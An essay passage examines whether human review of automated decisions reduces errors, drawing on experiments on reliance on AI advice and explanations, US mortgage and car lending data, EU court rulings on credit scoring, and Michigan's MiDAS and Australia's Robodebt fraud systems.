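Behavioural researchers have tested fairly directly what happens when people can correct a system's estimates. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how well 20 American pupils had done in a national maths test, and paid them more for more accurate predictions. Each pupil's profile listed nine facts, such as favourite subject, region and family background. Participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The study required 108 randomly chosen participants to submit the estimates unchanged and let the other 184 adjust them.

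Participants who had to accept the model's estimates chose the model 66 per cent of the time, and those who could adjust them chose it 7 percentage points more often. But the chance to adjust slightly raised the average error, from 17.4 percentiles to 18.0, whereas a safeguard should reduce it.

Participants in Sele and Chugunova's study changed 63 per cent of the estimates, so they were not rubber-stamping, but they did not focus on the bad ones. They adjusted 60 per cent of the worst quarter, which were at least 26 percentiles out, and 64 per cent of the rest. When they did adjust an estimate in the worst quarter, they moved it less than they moved the others.

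This is probably less strange than it sounds, because the model goes badly wrong when a pupil does far better or worse than the profile suggests, and a person reading the same profile has no way to know which pupils those are. Sele and Chugunova doubt that experts would have done better than students, because earlier research suggests that experts pay less attention to advice, including good advice.

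The result gives some support to Green's warning about false security. Participants who could intervene were more willing to use the model and more confident in their predictions, even though those predictions were worse. California's SB 947 lets a reviewer corroborate a dismissal using the same data that produced the system's output. A reviewer who does only that is in much the same position as the Swiss students.

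Other reviewers rarely intervene. RisCanvi is a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites older figures showing that staff agree with it 96.8 per cent of the time, even though only 18 per cent of its positive predictions prove right. Some caution about releasing prisoners may be deliberate, but whatever staff know about the prisoners, they correct at most 3.2 per cent of the assessments.

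### Which of the two is better alone

The Swiss experiment is one of many, and their results vary widely. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

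An agency that wants to give its caseworkers a new tool should look at how much the tool improves on people working alone. But a mandatory review usually adds a person to a system that could decide without one, so the natural comparison is with the system alone. In experiments where the AI outperformed people, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination outperformed both, and its gain over people alone was 0.46.

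In one of the pooled experiments, whether people improved on the AI's decisions depended on the task. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at identifying birds in photographs and at spotting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, which was worse than the AI alone. Since *e* was 27 per cent, the required ratio was 2.7 in both tasks, and only the people identifying birds exceeded it.

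Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment. That is discouraging for loan reviews, because banks normally buy a scoring system believing it predicts repayment better than their officers do. However, a system that is better on average can still be worse at a recognisable kind of case, and an average across experiments is weak evidence about whether reviewers could learn to spot such cases.

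The pooled experiments are also partly out of date, because they were published before mid-2023 and language models that can produce fluent arguments for an answer have spread widely since.

### Reviewing a fluent system

Recent experiments suggest that people are poor at noticing when an AI is wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could always decline to answer. In some conditions participants could get advice from an AI, and the researchers had chosen questions on which its advice was wrong. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* that the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44 per cent without AI to 3 per cent with it, and accuracy fell from 27 per cent to 9. Participants' confidence nearly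 doubled.

Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped somewhat. They asked for less advice, followed it less and admitted ignorance more often, though still far less often than people who had no AI. For a loan officer, the equivalent of saying "I don't know" is putting the file aside and asking the applicant for a document. A confident recommendation on the screen may make the officer less likely to take this step, which would have uncovered the nurse's repaid debt.

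Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reports another study, from the Wharton business school, in which people accepted wrong AI answers 80 per cent of the time. In the formula, *c* was therefore at most 20 per cent. If a system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, such reviewers would reduce the total number of errors only if they reversed fewer than about 1 in 95 correct outputs.

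Marcoccia and colleagues made the AI wrong on every question, which makes people's judgment look worse than it is. Someone who has usually had good answers from an AI is fairly sensible to trust the next one. The design also can't measure *f*, because participants never received correct advice to reject.

### Do explanations help?

Colorado requires reviewers to have enough information to understand the main factors behind an output. The obvious way to provide it is to include an explanation with each output. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average in the older experiments. Explanations written by language models do seem to change reviewers' decisions, sometimes for the worse.

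*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run in spring 2024 with MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social enterprises. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 real proposals for a health competition, with about two and a half minutes for each. Seventy-two were staff members and experienced judges, and most of the rest were students. GPT-4, now several generations old, had already recommended passing or rejecting each proposal. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: without the AI, with its recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

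Screeners made the same decision as GPT-4 in 54 per cent of cases when they couldn't see its recommendation, 73 per cent when they could, and 75 per cent when they also saw its reasons. Reasons made no significant difference to how screeners treated rejections based on facts they could check, but had a larger effect on rejections based on matters of opinion. Screeners rejected 24 per cent of the proposals in this second group when unaided, about 44 per cent when they saw only the recommendation, and about 56 per cent when they also saw the reasons. Overall, the experts moved towards GPT-4's decisions about as much as the students did.

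More agreement with the AI would be welcome if the AI was right, but GPT-4 was strict partly because the researchers chose a pass mark to meet the organisers' aim of screening out more than half the entries. It passed 42 per cent of the proposals, while unaided screeners passed 68 per cent. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that screeners with either kind of AI help outperformed those without it, but that the rationales made screeners more likely to follow the AI without improving the quality of their decisions.

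The newest version is less favourable to explanations. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that recommendations improved decisions when given alone but not when given with reasons. Screeners who read the reasons rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have let through. Loan and job applicants have most to fear from this kind of wrongful rejection. The screeners who read the reasons also made fewer "productive overrides", the paper's term for correctly going against a bad recommendation.

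*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues, reports the opposite result from an experiment with multiple-choice logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. It gives both rates used in the formula.

| What people saw | Wrong AI answers corrected (*c*) | Correct AI answers rejected (*f*) | *c* / *f* | Final accuracy |
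|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 27.5% | 37.5% | 0.7 | 48.5% |
| The answer and its estimated probability | 35.0% | 45.0% | 0.8 | 47.0% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 36.2% | 31.7% | 1.1 | 55.5% |
| The answer and a language model's explanation | 47.5% | 10.8% | 4.4 | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI got about 40 per cent of the questions wrong, so it would have scored 60 per cent alone. People who saw only its answer dragged that down to 48.5. People who read a language model's explanation raised it to 72.5, because they both caught more mistakes and rejected far fewer correct answers. (The ratios make people look somewhat worse than they would in a yes-or-no decision, where rejecting a wrong refusal automatically gives the right result. In a multiple-choice test, someone can spot a wrong answer and then choose another wrong one.)

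Even the best group would review an accurate system poorly. A system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases. A reviewer who corrected 47.5 per cent of those errors but rejected 10.8 per cent of the correct outputs would raise the total to almost 1,300. People would probably override less if they knew the system was that accurate, but they would have to override far less for their reviews to reduce errors.

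Explanations probably helped with the LSAT and not with the health proposals because everything needed to test an argument about an LSAT question is on the page, whereas a claim that a proposal lacks promise can only be more or less persuasive. The LSAT team's results on another task weakly support this. People who read an explanation recovered from 16.2 per cent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5 per cent for people who saw an estimated probability. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) recounts that the team first published its work under the title "The Persuasion Paradox". Its August revision reported that the differences in recovery on that task were not statistically significant and concluded that "no single support strategy is universally effective".

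By the same reasoning, a loan officer could check "the file lists an unpaid debt" against a bank statement, but "the applicant's overall profile suggests unreliability" gives her no specific fact to check.

Other recent results are mostly discouraging. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich and Dhooghe, 2026) reports a large experiment on classification tasks in which written explanations made people rely more on the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong, so *c* and *f* both fell and accuracy barely changed. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a study in which family doctors and members of the public judged pictures of skin lesions, and in some situations explanations did more harm than good. Reviewers may not even look at the explanations available to them. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises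 research by the economist Alex Chan in which people acting as loan officers often declined to see them.

### Seeing a bias and following it anyway

In all these experiments, the hard part for reviewers was noticing a mistake. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied a problem that was visible on the screen. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if the person they picked had performed well.

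About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men. The screen showed how each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade, and the instructions warned that relying on the generic system could lead to discrimination.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often, but not very often. Even when a system rated one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this behaviour as *algorithm aversion*, an unwillingness to take a system's advice, rather than automation bias.

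The advice still shifted the results. Without it, the professionals had favoured women. With the fair system they no longer did, and with the generic one they discriminated against women. The fair system did not remove bias by nationality, partly because people overrode it in favour of the applicants they preferred. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

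More information would not have fixed this, since the professionals had already been given the warning but lacked a reason to act on it. The experiment paid them for picking productive applicants, but not for treating men and women alike. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers described their role as representing their employer and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these reviewers had epistemic access but not fitting intentions. An employer that rewards its reviewers only for productive hires should expect similar behavior, even if it trains them on fairness.

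### What people knew and the system did not

There is good evidence from real work that reviewers can recognise a wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied child-abuse hotline staff who used a risk score to help decide which reports needed investigating. The staff changed their decisions when the score was introduced, so they weren't ignoring it. But they followed it less often when the displayed score misstated the risk, even where an override required a supervisor's approval. The system was much older than today's, but the staff were experienced and doing their own jobs. They also heard things on the calls that no stored record contains, which is probably one reason they did better than the Swiss students.

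People can add accuracy without being better than the system, as long as they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses across over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because their errors differed and tended to cancel out. This doesn't show that a doctor who approves or rejects an AI's diagnosis will do equally well, because seeing the AI's answer first may lead the doctor into the same error.

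Most of the laboratory studies give reviewers no information that the system lacks. Sele and Chugunova gave participants the same nine facts that the model used. Gaudeul and colleagues restricted their systems to characteristics that the professionals could also see. This design allows a clean comparison and is a fair test of a review in which an officer rereads the bank's own file, but not of one in which the nurse sends a letter from her old creditor, because the system never had the information in that letter.

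New evidence can also keep unjustified overrides rare. Suppose the officer at the nurse's bank overturns a refusal only when a document contradicts the file. Of 150 wrong refusals among 3,000, perhaps 60 result from a false entry, and she finds 50 of them. She also misreads a few papers and overturns 10 of the 2,850 correct refusals. Although she misses two-thirds of the wrong refusals, she is 95 times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a correct one. At that ratio, her reviews would reduce errors as long as more than about 1 per cent of the bank's refusals were wrong.

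## Human review in lending

American mortgage lenders have combined automated scoring with human underwriters since the mid-1990s. Since 2018, all but the smallest have had to report both the software's recommendation and their own decision to the government. Researchers can therefore see how often people depart from the recommendation, and whether they do so for or against the applicant.

### From application to underwriter

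*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) describes the stages of a mortgage application. A loan officer or a website first checks the applicant's credit score and stated income. Some people give up at this point and are never counted as refusals. The rest submit pay slips, tax returns and bank statements, and the lender enters their details into an automated underwriting system. Most lenders use one run by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-controlled companies that buy mortgages from lenders, or by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures loans to people with small deposits and lower credit scores.

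The system predicts the risk of default, checks the loan against the programme's rules and recommends whether to approve it. An underwriter in a separate department makes the final decision. The underwriter may forgive an old missed payment if the applicant can explain it, which is what the nurse with the repaid debt would need. But the underwriter may also refuse someone the system accepted, because the income can't be confirmed, the house is worth less than expected, or the application fails the lender's own stricter rules, known as *overlays*.

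Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's automated underwriting systems handled about two thirds of the mortgages made in 2023 (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025, *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics*). In the 1990s, Freddie Mac's system marked most applications either "accept" or "caution", and a "caution" file needed full manual underwriting before the loan could qualify. Some lenders ran every application through the software and manually underwrote only those it did not accept, so the applicants who got the most human attention were the ones the software would have turned down.

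### Underwriters refuse more people than they rescue

Bhutta and colleagues studied nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. The systems withheld a recommendation to approve in 6 per cent of cases, lenders refused 10 per cent, and the two disagreed in 9 per cent. These figures give the direction of the disagreements. If both refused *x* per cent, lenders alone refused 10 − *x* and the systems alone 6 − *x*. The last two add up to 9, so *x* is 3.5. The table repeats the calculation for White and Black applicants. Because the published figures are rounded, the last three rows could each be off by up to 0.75 percentage points.

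| Per 100 applications | All | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| System does not recommend approval | 6 | 5 | 14 |
| Lender refuses | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Both refuse | 3.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Lender refuses, system would approve | 6.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Lender approves, system would not | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

Lenders approved roughly 40 per cent of the applicants whom the systems had marked down, so their underwriters were not simply following the systems. But for each of these approvals, they refused between two and three applicants whom the systems would have accepted. Some of those refusals were no doubt right, since the systems use information that nobody has yet verified. Even so, a general duty of human review lets staff overrule the systems against applicants as well as in their favour.

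### The racial gap in refusals

Human discretion might also let prejudice back into lending, but underwriters produced only a slightly wider racial gap in refusals than the automated systems would have on their own. The systems, which are not allowed to use race or stand-ins for it such as neighbourhood, would have refused 14 per cent of Black applicants and 5 per cent of White ones. On average, Black applicants had credit scores about 40 points lower and larger debts relative to their incomes.

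After Bhutta and colleagues adjusted for the automated system's recommendation, credit scores, debts and other recorded factors, Black applicants were still 2 percentage points more likely to be refused than White applicants. The difference was about 1 point for Asian and Hispanic applicants. A study from the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Part of the remaining gap probably reflects facts missing from the data, such as savings. Lenders that were strict with White applicants had the largest unexplained gaps, and the most lenient lenders had almost none. The gaps were no smaller at online lenders, where borrowers rarely meet anyone.

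This is more reassuring than the Joint Research Centre's experiment, in which professionals overrode a fair system in favour of applicants they preferred. But American regulators watch mortgage lending unusually closely, and people also affect parts of the process other than the underwriting decision. In survey data, Black borrowers reported more delays than comparable White borrowers and were far more likely to have to redo paperwork. Lenders often attributed the unexplained refusals to incomplete applications or information they could not verify, and a review that depends on documents does less for people who get less help assembling them.

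### A required review that the government removed

Until August 2016, the FHA required a person to underwrite any loan to a borrower whose credit score was below 620 and whose debt payments exceeded 43 per cent of income. It then let the software approve such loans directly. In *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, Gao, Yi and Zhang estimated what would have happened without the change by using a comparison group of borrowers whom the rule had never covered. Of the lending studies, theirs comes closest to a direct test of a mandatory prior review.

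Dropping the human review requirement increased the number of loans to low-score borrowers by 10.3 per cent. Gao and colleagues found no sign that these borrowers fell behind more often than before at a given level of debt, even in places where unemployment rose most. The review had apparently led lenders to reject many people who would have repaid about as well as those they approved.

One explanation is that the extra information underwriters gathered did little to predict default. Another is that lenders feared the government would sue them over bad loans, and felt safer when the FHA's own software had approved the borrower. Lending grew by 16 per cent at banks, which Gao and colleagues expected to worry more about regulators, and by 11 per cent at other lenders. If the second explanation is right, human review made lenders less willing to approve borrowers.

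Removing mandatory human review benefited some borrowers more than others. Among those with low credit scores, lending rose by 11 per cent for White borrowers and 1 per cent for Black borrowers, partly because fewer Black borrowers sought the larger loans. The change also brought more risky loans into the FHA's insurance scheme, which raised its overall delinquency rate by 1.61 per cent in relative terms (from 5 per cent to 5.08 per cent, for example). Gao and colleagues estimate that the FHA could cover this by raising the annual premium for all borrowers by 0.0182 per cent of the loan, or about $36 a year on a $200,000 mortgage.

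The FHA brought manual underwriting back for some high-risk loans in March 2019. ABA Banking Journal (2019) reports that the agency blamed the requirement's removal in 2016 for a growing concentration of risky loans. The average borrower's credit score had dropped to 670, the lowest since 2008. Analysts quoted in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Higher-Risk Loans in Peril Under FHA’s Revised Policy* (2019) expected that many of the loans flagged for manual underwriting would never get FHA backing. Banker & Tradesman's *New Standards Expected to Depress FHA Mortgage Activity Among Small Lenders* reports that many smaller lenders refuse to underwrite manually because the loans are harder to sell, so referring an applicant to a person at those lenders amounts to a refusal. Borrowers also lost access to loans under the Illinois counselling pilot when lenders left the area.

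### Car loans assigned at random

A large American car lender introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and randomly assigned each application to the software or a human underwriter, which allowed a cleaner comparison of the two. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, analysed about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to 140,000 loans.

The software's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit than those handled by human underwriters, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower, down from nearly one in four. But the software's borrowers paid an interest rate 0.44 percentage points higher, which adds $4 or $5 a month to a five-year loan of $20,000. So the lender gained from automation, while borrowers who would have repaid either way were better off with a human underwriter.

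The underwriters had a commercial reason to be generous, because lenders compete to buy loans from dealers and a low rate helps win the business. The company had stricter rules for high-risk borrowers whose loans exceeded 125 per cent of the car's value, and human underwriters approved a cluster of risky loans just under that limit. After three years, the software's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. In the published version, Jansen and colleagues (2025) report that people did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on complex ones.

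These results don't show whether a person should check the software's decisions, because each application went to either a person or the software, not both. They also cover only loans that were made. Gao and colleagues note that the software approved fewer applicants, and nobody can observe how many of those it refused would have repaid. Khoei points out that many lenders still rely mainly on people despite the apparent advantages of automation. One reason may be that a model trained in ordinary years can badly misjudge borrowers after a shock such as the pandemic.

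### Lenders who know something about the borrower

People did better in an experiment that let them add their own knowledge to a score. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that rates business customers for *trade creditors*, suppliers that deliver goods before being paid. Its model recommended a credit limit for each customer. From the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers saw a slider for raising or lowering the limit and were told to use their "expertise and private information".

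Suppliers with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations, but their total lending did not change. They gave a few customers much more credit and many others slightly less. Over the next two months, the share of their lending that became overdue fell by 13 per cent more than at the other suppliers. This measure counts payments up to a month late, which are much less serious than a mortgage default.

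The whole improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little to go on. For companies that published accounts or used social media, the suppliers' judgement added nothing detectable. With customers that several suppliers were competing for, late payment got worse, though suppliers with the slider also saw a larger rise in orders. They may have accepted more risk to win sales. (Suppliers without the slider could already depart from the model to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less.)

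*The value of Man in AI and Man*, a set of slides, describes a Chinese lender to small businesses that used only loan officers until 2020, used only software from 2021, and brought officers back in mid-2023 to decide with the software's advice. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that officers added more profit beyond the software's advice when they drew on *soft information* (impressions and local knowledge that are hard to record in a database) and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

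How officers approach the advice also seems to matter. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the information-systems researcher Tian Lu found in a field experiment that loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when encouraged to question a system's recommendations. In some cases both lenders and borrowers gained. Such a result is rare in this literature because researchers usually measure profit and default but not the harm a refusal does to the applicant.

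### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

In Europe, a bank can argue that Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover a loan refusal that an officer signed off. The Court of Justice weakened that argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21).

A lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

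The court reasoned as follows:

1. Article 22 has three conditions: a decision, solely automated processing, and a legal or similarly significant effect.
2. "Decision" has a broad meaning, which can include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
3. SCHUFA calculated that probability automatically.
4. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the woman significantly, even though another company sent the refusal.

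A credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency could say it had decided nothing, and the lender usually couldn't explain a score it had not calculated.

A loan officer's signature then comes too late to take the case outside Article 22, because the agency has already made the automated decision. The bank would have to show that its officers give real weight to factors other than the score. The court set no percentage, but a record of overrides would be obvious evidence. A lender that approved 40 per cent of the applicants whose scores counted against them, as the American mortgage lenders did, could plausibly deny drawing strongly on the score, but a lender that approved 1 per cent would struggle to do so.

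The judgment helps applicants only in limited ways. It gives them rights against the agency rather than the lender that refused them. The exceptions for contracts, consent and national law still apply, although the court doubted that Germany's law on scoring was a valid basis and left the question to the German court. The judgment also concerned a score from an outside agency, whereas the nurse's bank calculates its own, so her case would depend on the simpler question of whether the officer had any real influence on the result.

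### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: an explanation someone can use

In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the court ruled on what a person can learn about such a score. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how the agency had reached its result.

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, which of her data it used and how. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far the result would have changed with different data might be. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against her right of access. A national law cannot impose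 a blanket ban on access in such cases.

The court linked this right to the right to contest a decision, since people can hardly challenge reasoning they have never seen. From the kind of explanation the court suggested, the nurse might learn that her score would have been 610 without the unpaid debt. She would then know what was wrong and which letter to send. The American adverse-action notice has a similar purpose, but lenders send it without being asked, while European applicants have to request the explanation.

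### Disputes over credit files

For decades, American law has required the credit agencies that hold the data to offer something close to review on request. When someone disputes an entry, the agency usually has 30 days under the Fair Credit Reporting Act to complete a reasonable reinvestigation. It must consider what the person sends, pass the dispute to the company that supplied the entry, and correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or cannot verify. That company must also investigate.

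The act doesn't require that a person do the investigating. Agencies commonly send disputes to the supplier electronically, with a standard code for the type of complaint, and the supplier can answer by comparing the entry with its own records. This catches the error if the agency attached a debt to the wrong person. But if the nurse's old creditor never recorded her last payment, its records will match the mistaken entry, and somebody will have to read her bank statement to find the error.

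### Whom the review protects

Prior review in lending protects the lender most reliably, because the lender hires the underwriters and decides what to reward. It catches inflated incomes and overvalued houses, and it can use what a supplier knows about an obscure customer. Lenders also learn more from bad loans than from wrong refusals, because a bad loan eventually shows up in the accounts with the underwriter's name on it, while a good customer whom the bank wrongly refused borrows elsewhere or goes without. An underwriter who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to refuse.

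Human review helps wrongly refused applicants when the underwriter has evidence the system lacked and the lender profits from acting on it. The mortgage figures suggest that this happens fairly often, though they can't show how many of the applicants approved on review had been misjudged by the system. The FHA's experience suggests that compulsory review can lead lenders to reject more good borrowers than it leads them to accept, at least when it applies to approvals as well as refusals.

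A borrower about to take an unaffordable loan is protected only to the extent that the lender expects to lose money on it. The car lender's human underwriters approved loans that failed more often than those the software approved, and they had a business reason to approve them. Protecting the borrower would require a reviewer who loses something when the borrower defaults, or at least gains nothing when the loan is made.

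## Human review in public benefits

A benefits claimant has only one agency, which can demand money back as well as withhold it, whereas a borrower wrongly refused by one bank can try another. Several governments have automated accusations of fraud or overpayment, with staff checking the cases in some programmes and almost nobody checking them in others. Audits and court cases have since shown how many of the accusations were correct.

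### How Michigan's system found fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from December 2020, describes the process:

1. MiDAS compared people's benefit claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, it spread the quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks.
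2. If someone seemed to have earned wages while drawing benefits, MiDAS sent a questionnaire. It asked whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to the money, with a list of possible answers.
3. MiDAS found intentional fraud if the person did not reply within 10 to 14 days. It also did so if they ticked "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed or reported for them, even if they had denied giving false information.
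4. It then demanded repayment, a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and interest. If the person did not pay, the agency could seize tax refunds and wages.

Suppose a carpenter earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost his job, and drew benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would assign him $500 in earnings for each of the 13 weeks, so eight weeks of legitimate claims would look like fraud.

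One of the contractors had recommended automation partly to change an "Agency culture where staff is reluctant" to find fraud because employees thought it too punitive. So before MiDAS, they had been giving claimants some protection, deserved or not, and the state bought the software partly to end it.

### Eighty-five per cent and 44 per cent

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later re-examined the old ones. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. Examiners reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone. They reversed 44 per cent of the 22,589 that it had referred to an investigator. (The more famous figure of 93 per cent, in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an early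 batch. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, examiners cleared 20,965 of 22,427 cases in it.)

The two groups probably contained different kinds of case, so investigators may not be the reason their cases had half the rate of false accusations. Examiners overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to reply, and federal inspectors reported that most of the fraud cases they looked at had been automatic decisions of this kind. If investigators received more of the people who had replied, a smaller share of their findings would have been overturned, however little they did.

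The labels are also unreliable. The agency counted about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement in May 2017, but 22,589 in August. By the August count, software alone had decided 64 per cent of the unappealed findings, but the court recorded an earlier agency estimate that only about 14.8 per cent of all findings were potentially automatic. Staff could decide a case by following the same yes-or-no rules as the software, and sometimes they just clicked a box to confirm that no reply had come.

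Michelle Davison's case shows how little staff involvement could mean. The agency posted her questionnaire to an address she thinks she had probably left. A later notice to the same address came back undelivered. In December 2014 she phoned to say she was living in a homeless shelter, but nobody sent the questionnaire again, and just over two weeks later the agency found she had committed fraud. A claims examiner later swore that he had decided the case on the information available and that his manager had approved it. Davison eventually appealed and won.

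The agency says that in most reversals, the claimant had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The original accusations were still wrong, because fraud requires intent. The penalties for fraud could be several times the overpayment.

Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down what went wrong in the investigators' cases that were reversed. Examiners reversed 47.5 per cent of the first 14,454 cases. The middle column below converts the paper's percentages into shares of all the cases examined.

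| Reason for reversal | Per 100 staff-involved cases | Could the first investigator have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 34 | Only by departing from the agency's usual practice |
| The claimant supplied new information when contacted | 7 | Probably, by contacting the claimant |
| Information arrived after the decision | 4 | Perhaps, by waiting |
| There had been no overpayment | 2 | Yes, in principle, by checking the claim |
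| A hearing office sent the case back | Under 1 | Unclear |

Most of these mistakes came from a rule that both staff and software applied. An investigator could read a whole file carefully and still reach the wrong answer if the agency accepted averaged wages as proof. Without those cases, the reversal rate would have been about 13 per cent, much closer to what one might expect from ordinary human error.

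A fair test would have sent similar cases at random to staff or to the software, as the American car lender did with loan applications. Without such a test, nobody can tell how much the investigators helped. They may well have helped a good deal, but they approved about 9,900 accusations that the agency later withdrew.

### Five levels of appeal that few people used

Claimants also had generous rights to request a review. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, the appeals court opinion published on FindLaw, describes how they could ask the agency to reconsider, appeal to an administrative judge, ask that judge for a rehearing, go to an appeal commission, and then go to court. Appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7 per cent of the total. The agency later reversed about 70 per cent of the rest.

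When people appealed, judges upheld the agency's misrepresentation findings only 8 per cent of the time, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The people who appealed probably had better cases than average, so this figure can't be applied to everyone. But the judges were clearly willing to disagree with the agency, and the larger failure happened before cases reached them.

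Michigan claimants had 30 days to protest, and many learned of the fraud accusation only after the deadline, when the state took their tax refunds. Those who received the letters got two notices with the same title and often different case numbers, and the fraud notice did not explain why the agency thought they had lied. Michigan's figures follow much the same pattern as those of the invented lender in the disclosure example, which corrected about one mistake in twenty because so few people got past each step.

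Michigan now requires staff to review every accusation of unemployment fraud, but complaints have continued. In Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), a lawyer for claimants says people call him every day with problems like the earlier ones. This is one lawyer's experience and gives no error rate, but it is what we would expect from the table if staff must work with poor evidence. The state separately agreed to a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

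### Robodebt: officers removed and evidence weakened

Australia made almost the same mistake with averaged wages, but on a larger scale. Its welfare department had long compared benefit records with tax records, but a mismatch only prompted an inquiry. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a 2017 paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, describes the old procedure. An officer asked the person for payslips and, if those did not settle the matter, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The officer could average someone's annual pay only after trying every other way to find the real figures. Officers handled about 20,000 cases a year.

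The automated version of the scheme that the press called Robodebt sent about 20,000 letters a week asking people to explain online what they had earned up to six years earlier. If they didn't, the system divided their employer-reported pay evenly between fortnights and used the result to calculate a debt. Australian benefits depend on what someone actually earned in each fortnight, so a student who worked only in the summer could appear to owe money for the rest of the year.

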